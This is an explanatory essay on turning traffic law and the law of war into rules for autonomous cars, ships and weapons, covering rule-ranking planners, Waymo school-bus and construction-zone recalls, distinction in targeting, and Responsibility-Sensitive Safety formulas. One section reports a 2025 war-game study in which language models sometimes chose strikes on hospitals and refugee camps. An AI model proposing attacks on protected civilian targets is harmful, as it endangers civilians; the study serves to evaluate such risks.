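When rules are ranked in a total order, a planner can solve one problem per rule. It first minimises violations of the top rule, then those of the second rule without making the first any worse, and so on. This is slow when there are many rules. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) combines all the rules into a single number instead.

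The method first sorts each rule's violations into numbered bands, with band 0 for full compliance. It then combines each plan's bands into one binary number, in which each rule has its own group of digits and the highest rule is on the left. A worse band on a higher rule therefore outweighs any differences on lower rules, just as 200 is larger than 199 because the hundreds count first. The plan with the smallest number is the best under the ranking. To find it, the planner samples many random combinations of steering and acceleration, shifts towards the better ones and repeats this 20 times with a narrowing range. It may miss the best plan because it tries only a limited number.

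Halder and colleagues ranked 12 rules by priority. Avoiding collisions came second, after the vehicle's physical limits. Making way for an ambulance came third, staying in lane sixth and giving way at intersections seventh. In a simulated left turn at a busy intersection, an ambulance came up behind the car. The car moved right, out of its lane, let the ambulance pass and returned. It then braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it.

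In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, the new planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for solving one rule at a time. The slower method also failed to find any plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where it succeeded, its plans were about as good as the new planner's. The new planner is still too slow to replan at every step, because its average time is nearly twice the 0.2 seconds between steps. It also assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, so it cannot anticipate a driver who suddenly pulls out. Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or an automatic check to approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule, with a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is refused.

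### Partial orders with several vehicles

Other drivers react to what a car does, and a duty towards one of them can conflict with a duty towards another. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) study this problem for ships in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea cover only pairs of vessels, so a ship may have to hold its course because another is overtaking it and also turn because a third is crossing its path.

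In a posetal game, each player judges outcomes by a partially ordered set of criteria. Lercher and colleagues start from a short legal guideline that ranks avoiding collisions above both the duty to give way and the duty to hold course, but doesn't rank those two duties against each other. For any encounter, software works out which duties each ship has towards every other ship and ranks them by the guideline. It then looks for equilibria, which are combinations of routes in which no ship, changing only its own route, could do better by its own criteria.

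Shipowners can add private goals, such as a short route, that rank below the legal duties, and can rank duties that the law leaves unranked. Lercher and colleagues prove that this can only remove equilibria, so private goals cannot make an unlawful combination of routes acceptable. In one encounter of three ships, the law alone allowed 102 equilibria. Adding the owners' performance goals left 17, and two further priorities reduced these to 11 and then 6. The ships can find the equilibria without disclosing their goals. Each ship proposes the combinations that are stable as far as it can tell, and the combinations that every ship proposes are the equilibria.

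The tests covered seven simulated encounters of two to four ships. No ships collided in the chosen equilibria, but in five encounters at least one ship broke a lesser rule. An audit classified all these breaches as forced, meaning the ship could not have reduced the breach without doing worse on a rule that ranked above the broken one or had no set ranking against it. In four more tests, one ship ignored the law and sailed straight for its goal. The audit identified the offender in three, and in the fourth the straight course happened to be lawful.

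Lercher and colleagues report no computing times. Their software checked every combination of routes, up to 164,934 in one encounter, and this total grows exponentially with the number of ships. They say real vessels would need much faster solvers. They expect the method to suit road traffic, where many rules also apply between pairs of vehicles, but have not tested it there.

### When a trivial breach outweighs a grave one

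The main objection to a strict ranking is that the smallest breach of a high rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. Suppose that moving 10 centimetres past the stop line would let the ambulance through 20 seconds sooner. If stopping at the red light ranks above making way for the ambulance, the car does not move. Halder and colleagues give a similar example with abstract scores, where lower is better. A plan scoring 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower one beats a plan scoring 3.006 and 2.

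They reply by using thresholds. If scores of 3.005 and 3.006 fall into the same band, the options tie on the higher rule and the lower one decides. This works for small differences between two breaches, but not for the ambulance, because band 0 contains only perfect compliance and a breach of 10 centimetres is already in band 1. An engineer could write a tolerance into the rule so that the first half metre past the line scores zero, but then the car may use that half metre for any lower-ranked reason, including passenger comfort. Thresholds also create boundaries where a tiny difference moves a breach into the next band.

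A partial order avoids the problem by leaving the two rules unranked, so neither automatically takes priority. But the rulebook then no longer settles the cases where people want an answer. It also weakens the audit of the ships, because a grave breach counts as forced if every way of reducing it would worsen an unranked rule, even slightly.

Weights take the size of each breach into account. With one point per second of ambulance delay, 3 per metre past the line and 10 per metre of pavement, staying put scores 20 points, edging forward 14 and pulling onto the pavement 16. The car edges forward because that has the lowest total. At 4 points per metre past the line, edging forward would score 18, so the car would pull onto the pavement. Few people could say whether 3 or 4 is right, and Halder and colleagues note that suitable weights vary greatly between situations. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn,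 a co-inventor of rulebooks, has nevertheless said that today's autonomous systems often combine all their goals into a single total like this, according to Iowa State University.

Rulebooks allow a compromise in which developers assign weights to rules of equal rank but keep a strict order between ranks. This seems the most workable answer if there are few ranks and human safety is at the top. The objection to strict priority then matters only between ranks, where rules should differ enough in importance to make strict priority reasonable.

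### Exceptions nobody foresaw

All these methods resolve conflicts between rules that someone has already written down, so they don't help with unforeseen exceptions. Compiling the rules makes this problem worse in one respect, because declaring a list of exceptions complete excludes any others from the model.

Suppose a private car, instead of an ambulance, is behind the autonomous car at the red light, taking a badly wounded person to hospital. It has no siren, so the rule about ambulances does not apply, and under all three rankings above the autonomous car stays where it is. A general principle of Dutch law allows a person to break a criminal provision in such emergencies if this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. An engineer could add that principle as another exception, but the autonomous car would then have to judge what is necessary and which interests are legitimate.

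## Recognising what a rule refers to, from school buses to civilians

The rules for cars and armies refer to things like school buses, police officers and civilians, but the systems receive only pixels, radar echoes, radio signals or database records. Some part of the software has to conclude from these that, for example, a school bus is standing ahead with its lights flashing. The school bus formula assumes that this recognition problem has already been solved.

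How hard the problem is depends on what makes something a member of the category:

| Membership depends on | On the road | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | a school bus's flashing red lights | a red cross on a hospital roof |
| Behaviour | impeding other traffic | firing at troops |
| Intention | a pedestrian who is about to cross | a fighter who wants to surrender |
| Status | a closed lane, an authorised official | membership of an army |

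Categories defined by appearance are the easiest to recognise, since lawmakers chose these signs to be noticed. Behaviour takes time to observe, and classifying it often depends on context. A stationary car, for example, impedes traffic on a clear road but not in a queue. Intention has to be inferred. Status comes from somebody's decision, such as an agency's order to close a lane, and may leave no visible trace. The law therefore often attaches a sign to it, such as a row of cones or a uniform, but the sign can be missing or false. A soldier who takes off the uniform is still a soldier, and a man in a police costume has no authority to direct traffic.

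### School buses

American school buses should be easy to recognise. They are yellow, with flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a stop sign that folds out from the side. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a bus that was letting children off. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a summary by the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near the children, and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop arm.

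The regulator opened an investigation in October. It thought more incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 such incidents. In one, a car drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

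Waymo's December recall of 3,067 vehicles was a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. The cars had detected the school buses, since they were stopping or had already stopped for them. But Waymo had also designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified the car as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

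The software therefore misclassified the car's behaviour. A car that waits for a bus with flashing red lights isn't holding it up in any relevant sense, because the bus driver wants the car to wait. The software also ranked the rules wrongly, since even a car that is in the way should stay put while children are crossing. Waymo fixed the ranking, so the software no longer puts clearing the way above remaining stationary for the bus. Even if the misclassification still occurs, it should now be harmless in front of a school bus.

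Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the fault and no collisions. The Austin district complained that five of its 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that can't explain violations in 2026.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, described one of these later violations in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a bus in Austin had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question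 to a remote assistant, a person who advises the software from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Here the rule and the car's first reaction were both right, but the human assistant wrongly answered a question that was only about appearance. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding in its headline, because the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. Investigators still have to establish several things, including what the assistant could see. The design was also partly to blame, since it allowed one wrong answer to release the car. Waiting for a bus whose signals are off delays the car by a minute, while driving past one that is loading children could kill somebody. Designers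 could therefore require stronger evidence for going than for staying.

Human drivers break this rule too. Five of them passed the same bus that morning, and School Bus Fleet reports thousands of such violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by humans. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so these counts don't show which commit more violations per mile.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays,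 and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

### Construction zones and a police traffic break

A construction zone is defined by its status. An authority has closed part of the road, and cones and signs mark the closure. The signs are standard, but their layout changes from night to night. A car can fit between two cones, so software that looks only for free space would treat the gap as open road.

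Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in two cities in spring 2026. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that six of these events happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs closing the ramps. Both perception and the map seem to have failed. The software did not recognise the signs, but an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away anyway, because the closures had been planned in advance.

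On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a fault in the ranking of rules, as with the school buses, and the second a fault in perception. In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and it addressed both faults. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone, which is a sensible precaution when they cannot yet be certain. Other changes gave the company better information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more once a car was inside a zone.

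Freeway rides resumed in stages from late June. They returned to the Bay Area around the end of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). The June repairs were not enough to stop three cars from entering an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The cause isn't public, so it could again be recognition, priorities or missing information about the closure.

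The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers typically drive slowly from side to side across the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. No sign announces the break, and the lanes ahead may be empty. A driver has to recognise the police car by its appearance, notice that it is not being driven normally, and understand that the officer wants everyone to stay behind. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to slow it down. The software may have failed to recognise the police car as one, or it may have recognised it but treated it as a slow vehicle to overtake. These faults would need different repairs, and the footage alone is not enough to tell which occurred.

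California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It said they were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including those outside California, and had not resumed them by 20 November (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*). Rides on ordinary streets continue. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must prove that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

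The ban is regimentation on a large scale. A car that never enters a freeway doesn't have to recognise a freeway construction zone. The Austin school district had similarly asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were being picked up and dropped off. Both measures work without better perception, but they also prevent a great deal of lawful driving.

Potter notes that Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That may well be true, and it matters more than citations do, but it does not measure how often the cars break traffic law. A car can illegally pass many school buses without hitting a child, and none of those violations would appear in its crash record.

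### Whom and what an army may attack

Distinction is the duty in war to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The main text on distinction is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Many countries have joined it, and much of what it says on the subject binds the others as customary law.

Combatants are, roughly, the members of a country's armed forces other than medical staff and chaplains. An army may attack them even when they are asleep, because their status makes them lawful targets. A uniform makes this status visible. In many wars today, however, at least one side consists of armed groups whose members dress like civilians.

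Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 sets three conditions for this. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to harm protected people or objects, it must cause this harm directly, and it must be designed to support one side against the other. By this test, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part, whereas one who drives it from the factory to a port is not. The truck and its crates could look the same on camera in both cases. Under the guidance, people whose continuing role in an armed group is to fight can also be targeted for as long as they have that role. This is again a matter of status, which armies may try to establish from records such as communications data.

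Soldiers who are out of the fight are protected, whatever their uniform. The treaty covers anyone the enemy has captured, anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and anyone who is unconscious or too badly wounded or sick to defend himself. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

Objects such as bridges, ports and power stations often serve both soldiers and civilians. People call them dual-use, but Drinkall (2025) points out in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that the law has no category between military objectives and civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage. An attack on it must still meet the limits on civilian harm.

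Sensors can help with all four, but to very different degrees:

| | What a sensor could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformed combatants | uniform, weapons, type of vehicle | whether a soldier is a medic, or is out of the fight |
| Civilians taking a direct part | firing a weapon, planting a visible bomb | the purpose of less obvious acts, and when the participation began or ended |
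| Fighters who surrender or are wounded | raised hands, a white flag, a dropped weapon | whether somebody lying still is wounded, hiding or taking aim |
| Dual-use objects | the type of object, military traffic on it | what the army uses it for, and what destroying it would achieve that day |

Uniformed soldiers and military vehicles are the easiest for a machine to recognise. Even with these, correct identification isn't enough, because a soldier who raises both hands can change from a lawful target to a protected person within a second.

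### Recognising only what an army must not attack

One response is to design a less ambitious system. The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed what they call minimally just AI. A person would still choose the target, but the weapon would look for signs that an attack is forbidden, such as a red cross or a gesture of surrender, and would stop the attack if it found one. It would not have to establish that anybody is a lawful target.

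The strength of this proposal is that it can help civilians and medics but not harm them, as long as nothing else changes. If the weapon misses a red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. If it detects one that isn't there, the army loses a chance to fire.

Protected symbols are a promising start because they are defined by how they look and have a few standard designs. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical services, and other symbols mark protected categories such as civil defence and cultural property. But a thermal camera registers heat, so a cross in ordinary red paint may hardly show up, and smoke, dirt or a low angle can hide a symbol from any camera.

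The symbols also don't always match the legal category. A hospital without a red cross is still a hospital, and most civilians wear no sign at all. A medical unit that does display the symbol can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack, normally after a warning. An enemy who knows that the weapon never attacks anything marked with a red cross could paint one on an ammunition store. The law forbids this, but that won't deter everyone. Designers could have the weapon refer such cases to a commander instead of permanently abandoning the attack. This would remove much of the incentive to cheat, but it would rely on the commander's judgement.

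Surrender is harder to recognise, because no single gesture defines it. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on the island of Faylaka waved white cloths at an unarmed American drone, and the people watching its video understood that they were surrendering. It would be reasonable to train a classifier on white cloth and raised hands, but a wounded man may be unable to make either gesture, and a crew inside a tank or submarine may have no way to show one.

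A case from Iraq shows that recognising a surrender may not be enough. In February 2007 an American helicopter crew reported that two men were trying to surrender. According to a military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a lawyer advised the crew that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. If the log is accurate, the legal advice was wrong, because the treaty makes no exception for aircraft. A weapon that automatically broke off its attack when it detected a surrender would have spared the two men, at least for the moment, but somebody would still have had to decide how to take them prisoner.

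The proposal therefore seems worth adopting where the detection works, but it carries one serious risk. Officers who know that the weapon checks for protected people may check less carefully themselves, and may treat the absence of an alarm as permission. The claim that civilians can only gain would then no longer hold. An army could test for this in exercises by comparing officers' decisions with and without the software.

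### Language models choosing targets

A machine that recognises a hospital may still recommend bombing it. Drinkall tested for this in 2025 with three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. All three companies had contracts with the US defence department, but the models tested were the public ones, not military versions.

In each simulation, six invented countries faced an air conflict, and one model played all of them for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. A model, given a separate prompt, then summarised the results for the next turn. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets, such as a bridge, and five on civilian targets, such as a refugee camp or a hospital. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model,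 with ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, eastern Europe and the Middle East.

To measure the harm, Drinkall gave every dual-use and civilian strike a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks of the same kind. The numbers run from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The main results were:

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
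| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Every model sometimes struck civilian targets in the simulations, and the expected deaths per strike rose as the crisis went on. A single-question test would miss this increase. The number of civilian strikes per simulation differed by a statistically significant amount only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and the region made little difference overall.

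The list of actions named each target, so the models did not have to work out from an image whether a building was a hospital. They sometimes chose to strike protected targets anyway. Better sensors would not prevent this failure to follow the rule. A simple filter might, by removing strikes on anything labelled as a hospital or a refugee camp, but on a battlefield a person or system would first have to supply those labels.

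Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices per simulation. Picking from the list at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, compared with 3.47 for the worst model, so the models were avoiding civilian targets, though not reliably. Random picking would also have produced about 42 dual-use strikes, which the models avoided less. This difference fits the law, since dual-use strikes can be legal.

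Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the options are strikes may have encouraged aggression. The categories are also rough, since every commercial airport counts as civilian and every railway station as dual-use, whereas under the treaty a site's status depends on how it is used. The models are now old, and newer ones may choose differently. Drinkall stresses that the duty of distinction binds people, not software, so the results measure how often a model would propose something that an officer should reject.

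Mavi and colleagues ran a more direct test, also in 2025, by giving models unlawful targeting orders and recording whether they refused. Drinkall thinks refusal is useful evidence but too narrow, because a model that rejects a blatant order could still drift towards unlawful targets over a long crisis without being ordered to.

### Whether distinction requires an understanding of intentions

Opponents of autonomous weapons, among them the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, have long doubted that a machine could ever apply the principle of distinction. One version of the argument runs:

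1. To select targets lawfully, a weapon must tell the people it may attack from those it may not.
2. Where fighters wear no uniform, the difference lies in what people are doing and why.
3. Working out why people act as they do requires an understanding of their intentions.
4. Machines lack this understanding.
5. So machines cannot select targets lawfully where fighters wear no uniform.

Suppose a man is digging beside a road at night. He may be burying a bomb, or clearing an irrigation ditch on his farm while it is cool. A soldier who knows the area might remember that the fields are dry and that the farmer's cousin was digging there yesterday. Both cases look the same on camera, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how people live.

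The third premise is slightly too strong, because the law mostly relies on outward signs. A soldier must *clearly express* an intention to surrender, and the Red Cross guidance is based on the objective purpose of an act, not the state of mind of each person involved. A machine would not have to read the farmer's thoughts, but it would still have to work out what the digging is for, which is nearly as difficult in this example.

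The fourth premise has become weaker since it was first proposed. Software now describes scenes and suggests plausible motives for the people in them, and driving systems routinely predict what other road users intend. The principle of distinction depends on how often such predictions are right when the stakes are high, not on the philosophical question of whether they amount to understanding. The school bus recall is a warning, because the fault came from a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The argument is therefore more convincing when it is based on reliability than on what machines can never do, but that version has to be checked against evidence and could stop being true.

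One objection is that people make these mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually do better than people, partly because a robot has no life to protect and can hold fire until the target's identity is certain. It would be unreasonable to demand perfection only from machines, but Arkin's argument doesn't show that they already do better. Showing that would require error rates for both under similar conditions, and armies rarely publish either.

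Many machines can also make the same error at once. A frightened soldier's misjudgement is usually that soldier's alone, but one software release put the same fault into 3,067 cars, and seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on a single day. A weapon that errs less often than soldiers on average could still do enormous damage if all its errors happened at once, before anyone could switch it off.

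Another objection is that some environments contain no civilians who could be mistaken for fighters. Ships already carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and a missile has neither intentions nor civilian status. The objection is right about such cases, because the argument applies only to places where fighters wear no uniform and gives no reason to forbid these guns. But somebody has to establish that an area is free of civilians, and civilians may enter it later. The *Vincennes* was at sea, but beneath a civilian air route. An area without civilians can also contain soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender.

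Finally, designers can program a weapon not to attack when it is uncertain whether a target is lawful. The treaty already requires this in part, since an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Software could attack only if its estimated probability that a target is lawful exceeds, say, 99%, so it would not fire at the man by the road. Such a weapon would need to detect when it had failed to work out a person's intentions, but it wouldn't need to understand them. An army may find it useless in a city, where it might almost never fire, but holding fire does not violate the principle of distinction.

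This is the best of the three objections, but it depends on the estimates being accurate, so that targets rated 99% likely to be lawful are lawful 99 times out of 100. Software can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, especially in situations unlike its training examples. Even an accurate 99% estimate allows up to one wrong target in a hundred, and the treaty sets no numerical limit on doubt. Engineers can check the estimates beforehand on recorded scenes, but an enemy has good reason to behave differently from the people in the recordings.

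When the software reports doubt, someone also has to resolve it. The Waymo car in Austin took the approach recommended in this objection. It stopped, held its position and referred the question to a person, who gave the wrong answer.

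## Vague standards and unwritten customs on the road

An autonomous car can recognise everything around it correctly and still fail to determine what a rule requires. Dutch law forbids causing danger on the road, but no sensor measures danger, and the statute sets no numerical threshold. Drivers also follow unwritten customs, such as letting one car in where two lanes merge.

### Open texture

A legal term has open texture if its wording does not settle whether it applies to some new cases. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart's standard example is a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban clearly covers a car, but people can argue about whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car.

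Ambiguity is a different problem, in which a text has two or more separate meanings and the reader has to work out which one the author intended. If a sign bans "buses and lorries over 7.5 tonnes", the weight limit may apply to both or only to the lorries. According to Prakken, the Dutch traffic regulations arguably contain no ambiguous sentence structures.

People can know every fact of a case, agree on what the words mean, and still disagree about whether an open-textured term applies. Somebody with authority then has to decide. A better measurement helps only when a fact is missing, such as how fast a car was going.

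Californian police stopped a Google car for driving at 24 miles an hour in a 35-mile-an-hour zone. The speed, the limit and the long queue behind the car were all known, but the legal standard was vague. The law protects the "normal and reasonable movement of traffic" and makes an exception where a lower speed is "necessary for safe operation". Google could have argued that its safety cap on speed fell under this exception. The police evidently disagreed, with some reason, because Google had chosen the cap in advance for all such roads and not in response to a hazard on this one. The speed limit was no defence either, and Prakken notes that it prohibits driving faster but arguably does not permit every lower speed.

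In the Netherlands the same driving would violate Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, the general ban on causing danger or impeding traffic. Detailed regulations remove much of the vagueness by specifying what safe driving consists of, and Article 5 remains as a fallback for dangerous behaviour that they don't cover. For example, if a ball rolls into the street from a playground and a car passes at exactly the speed limit, the car has broken no specific rule, but a court could well find that it caused danger.

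The duty to keep right "as much as possible" has open texture too. If it meant as far right as physically possible, cars would have to drive against the kerb. Prakken reads it as keeping as far right as is reasonable in the traffic, which presumably leaves room for parked cars' doors to open. The formal version of this article replaced the phrase with a duty to keep to the rightmost lane. A computer can check that duty, but the rule no longer covers where in the lane the car should be.

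### Turning a vague duty into a number

Prakken argues that a car needs only a policy that complies with the law, not the full legal meaning of a vague term. Dutch drivers, for example, must not make unnecessary noise. A designer can satisfy this rule without defining "unnecessary" by having the car sound its horn only to prevent a collision.

This works when a duty limits behaviour in only one direction, because the designer can choose a value that clearly complies. Under Article 5, however, driving faster may cause danger and driving slower may impede traffic, so there may be no speed that avoids both. Google chose a cautious speed to limit danger, but it was too low for the traffic.

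Even a vague term that applies to a narrow situation can require a choice of interpretation. In the Netherlands a yellow light means stop, unless the car is so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible". At 50 km/h, a car that takes one second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) needs 38 metres to stop, or 30 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². If the light turns yellow when the car is 35 metres away, the car must stop if braking at 6 m/s² counts as reasonable, but may drive on if the reasonable limit is 4 m/s².

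Prakken doubts that designers could learn such boundaries from court decisions in Dutch accident law, because the method needs many decided cases, a stable set of relevant factors and few inconsistencies, and the case law meets none of these conditions. He suggests that government and industry develop standards together, perhaps drawing on the guidelines that insurers use to settle claims among themselves.

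### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to turn a general duty into formulas comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care in tort law, the law on compensation for harm. Under this duty, people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it.

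RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the model imagines a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and may even be accelerating during that moment, before it brakes as well. The distance is safe if the cars still do not touch. The minimum is

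d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols stand for the following:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | minimum distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car | to be calculated |
| v | speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| w | speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 1 s |
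| a | highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b | lowest braking rate of the rear car after the response time | 4 or 6 m/s² |
| B | highest braking rate of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The terms before the minus sign add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's. In the example, the rear car travels 21.5 metres during its response time and reaches 23 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops after 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 44.1 metres to brake, and the minimum falls to about 41 metres.

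The other assumptions matter as much. Each row below changes a single value and keeps the rest of the example as it was, with the rear car braking at 4 m/s² unless the row says otherwise:

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 62.6 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 40.6 m |
| Response time of half a second | 43.2 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 45.0 m |
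| Front car can stop instantly | 87.6 m |

RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time the rear car may not accelerate by more than a, and then it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. Before any collision there must be a moment when the gap first becomes unsafe, and at that moment there is still just enough room for the prescribed response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed that no such collisions occur, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

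The proof works whether b is 4 or 6, so it can't be used to choose between them. A car driving 50 metres behind another at 20 m/s violates the duty of care under one value and satisfies it under the other. The formula makes it possible to check whether a car meets the duty, but whoever picks the parameters decides what the duty requires.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and argue that regulators should set the values. They say a high value for B covers nearly every way the front car might brake but leads to extremely defensive driving. With no upper limit on B, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They also expect different values for wet or icy roads, and for robotic cars, which respond faster than people.

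If a designer assumes a value of 6 for b, the car can keep a shorter gap, but it must then actually brake that hard when the gap becomes unsafe. Such hard braking is unpleasant for passengers and demanding for the driver behind.

One way to test the values is to compare them with advice that people already follow. The British Highway Code tells drivers to leave at least two seconds to the vehicle in front on faster roads, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² gives almost exactly that gap, while braking at 4 m/s² gives just over three seconds. On a busy road, other drivers would probably move into the longer gap, forcing the car to fall back again.

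### The careful and competent driver

British law judges the safety of self-driving vehicles against human drivers rather than by a set distance. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary uses to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. According to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), these principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

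The phrase is already familiar to British courts. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* calls it the legal benchmark for judging whether someone is driving safely. The department's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), places this benchmark above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

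The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, and concludes that such vehicles do better than an average human driver. The research does not yet show that they match a careful and competent driver, and results may differ on British roads.

Before the Act, the Law Commissions, the official bodies that propose legal reforms, consulted on two alternatives. One would have required a vehicle to be as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the other would have required it only to be safer than the average driver. Opinions were divided. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious standard and others because they thought the vehicles could not meet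 it.

The draft of June 2026 contains ten principles. Vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
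9. drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for;
10. suit the territory where they operate.

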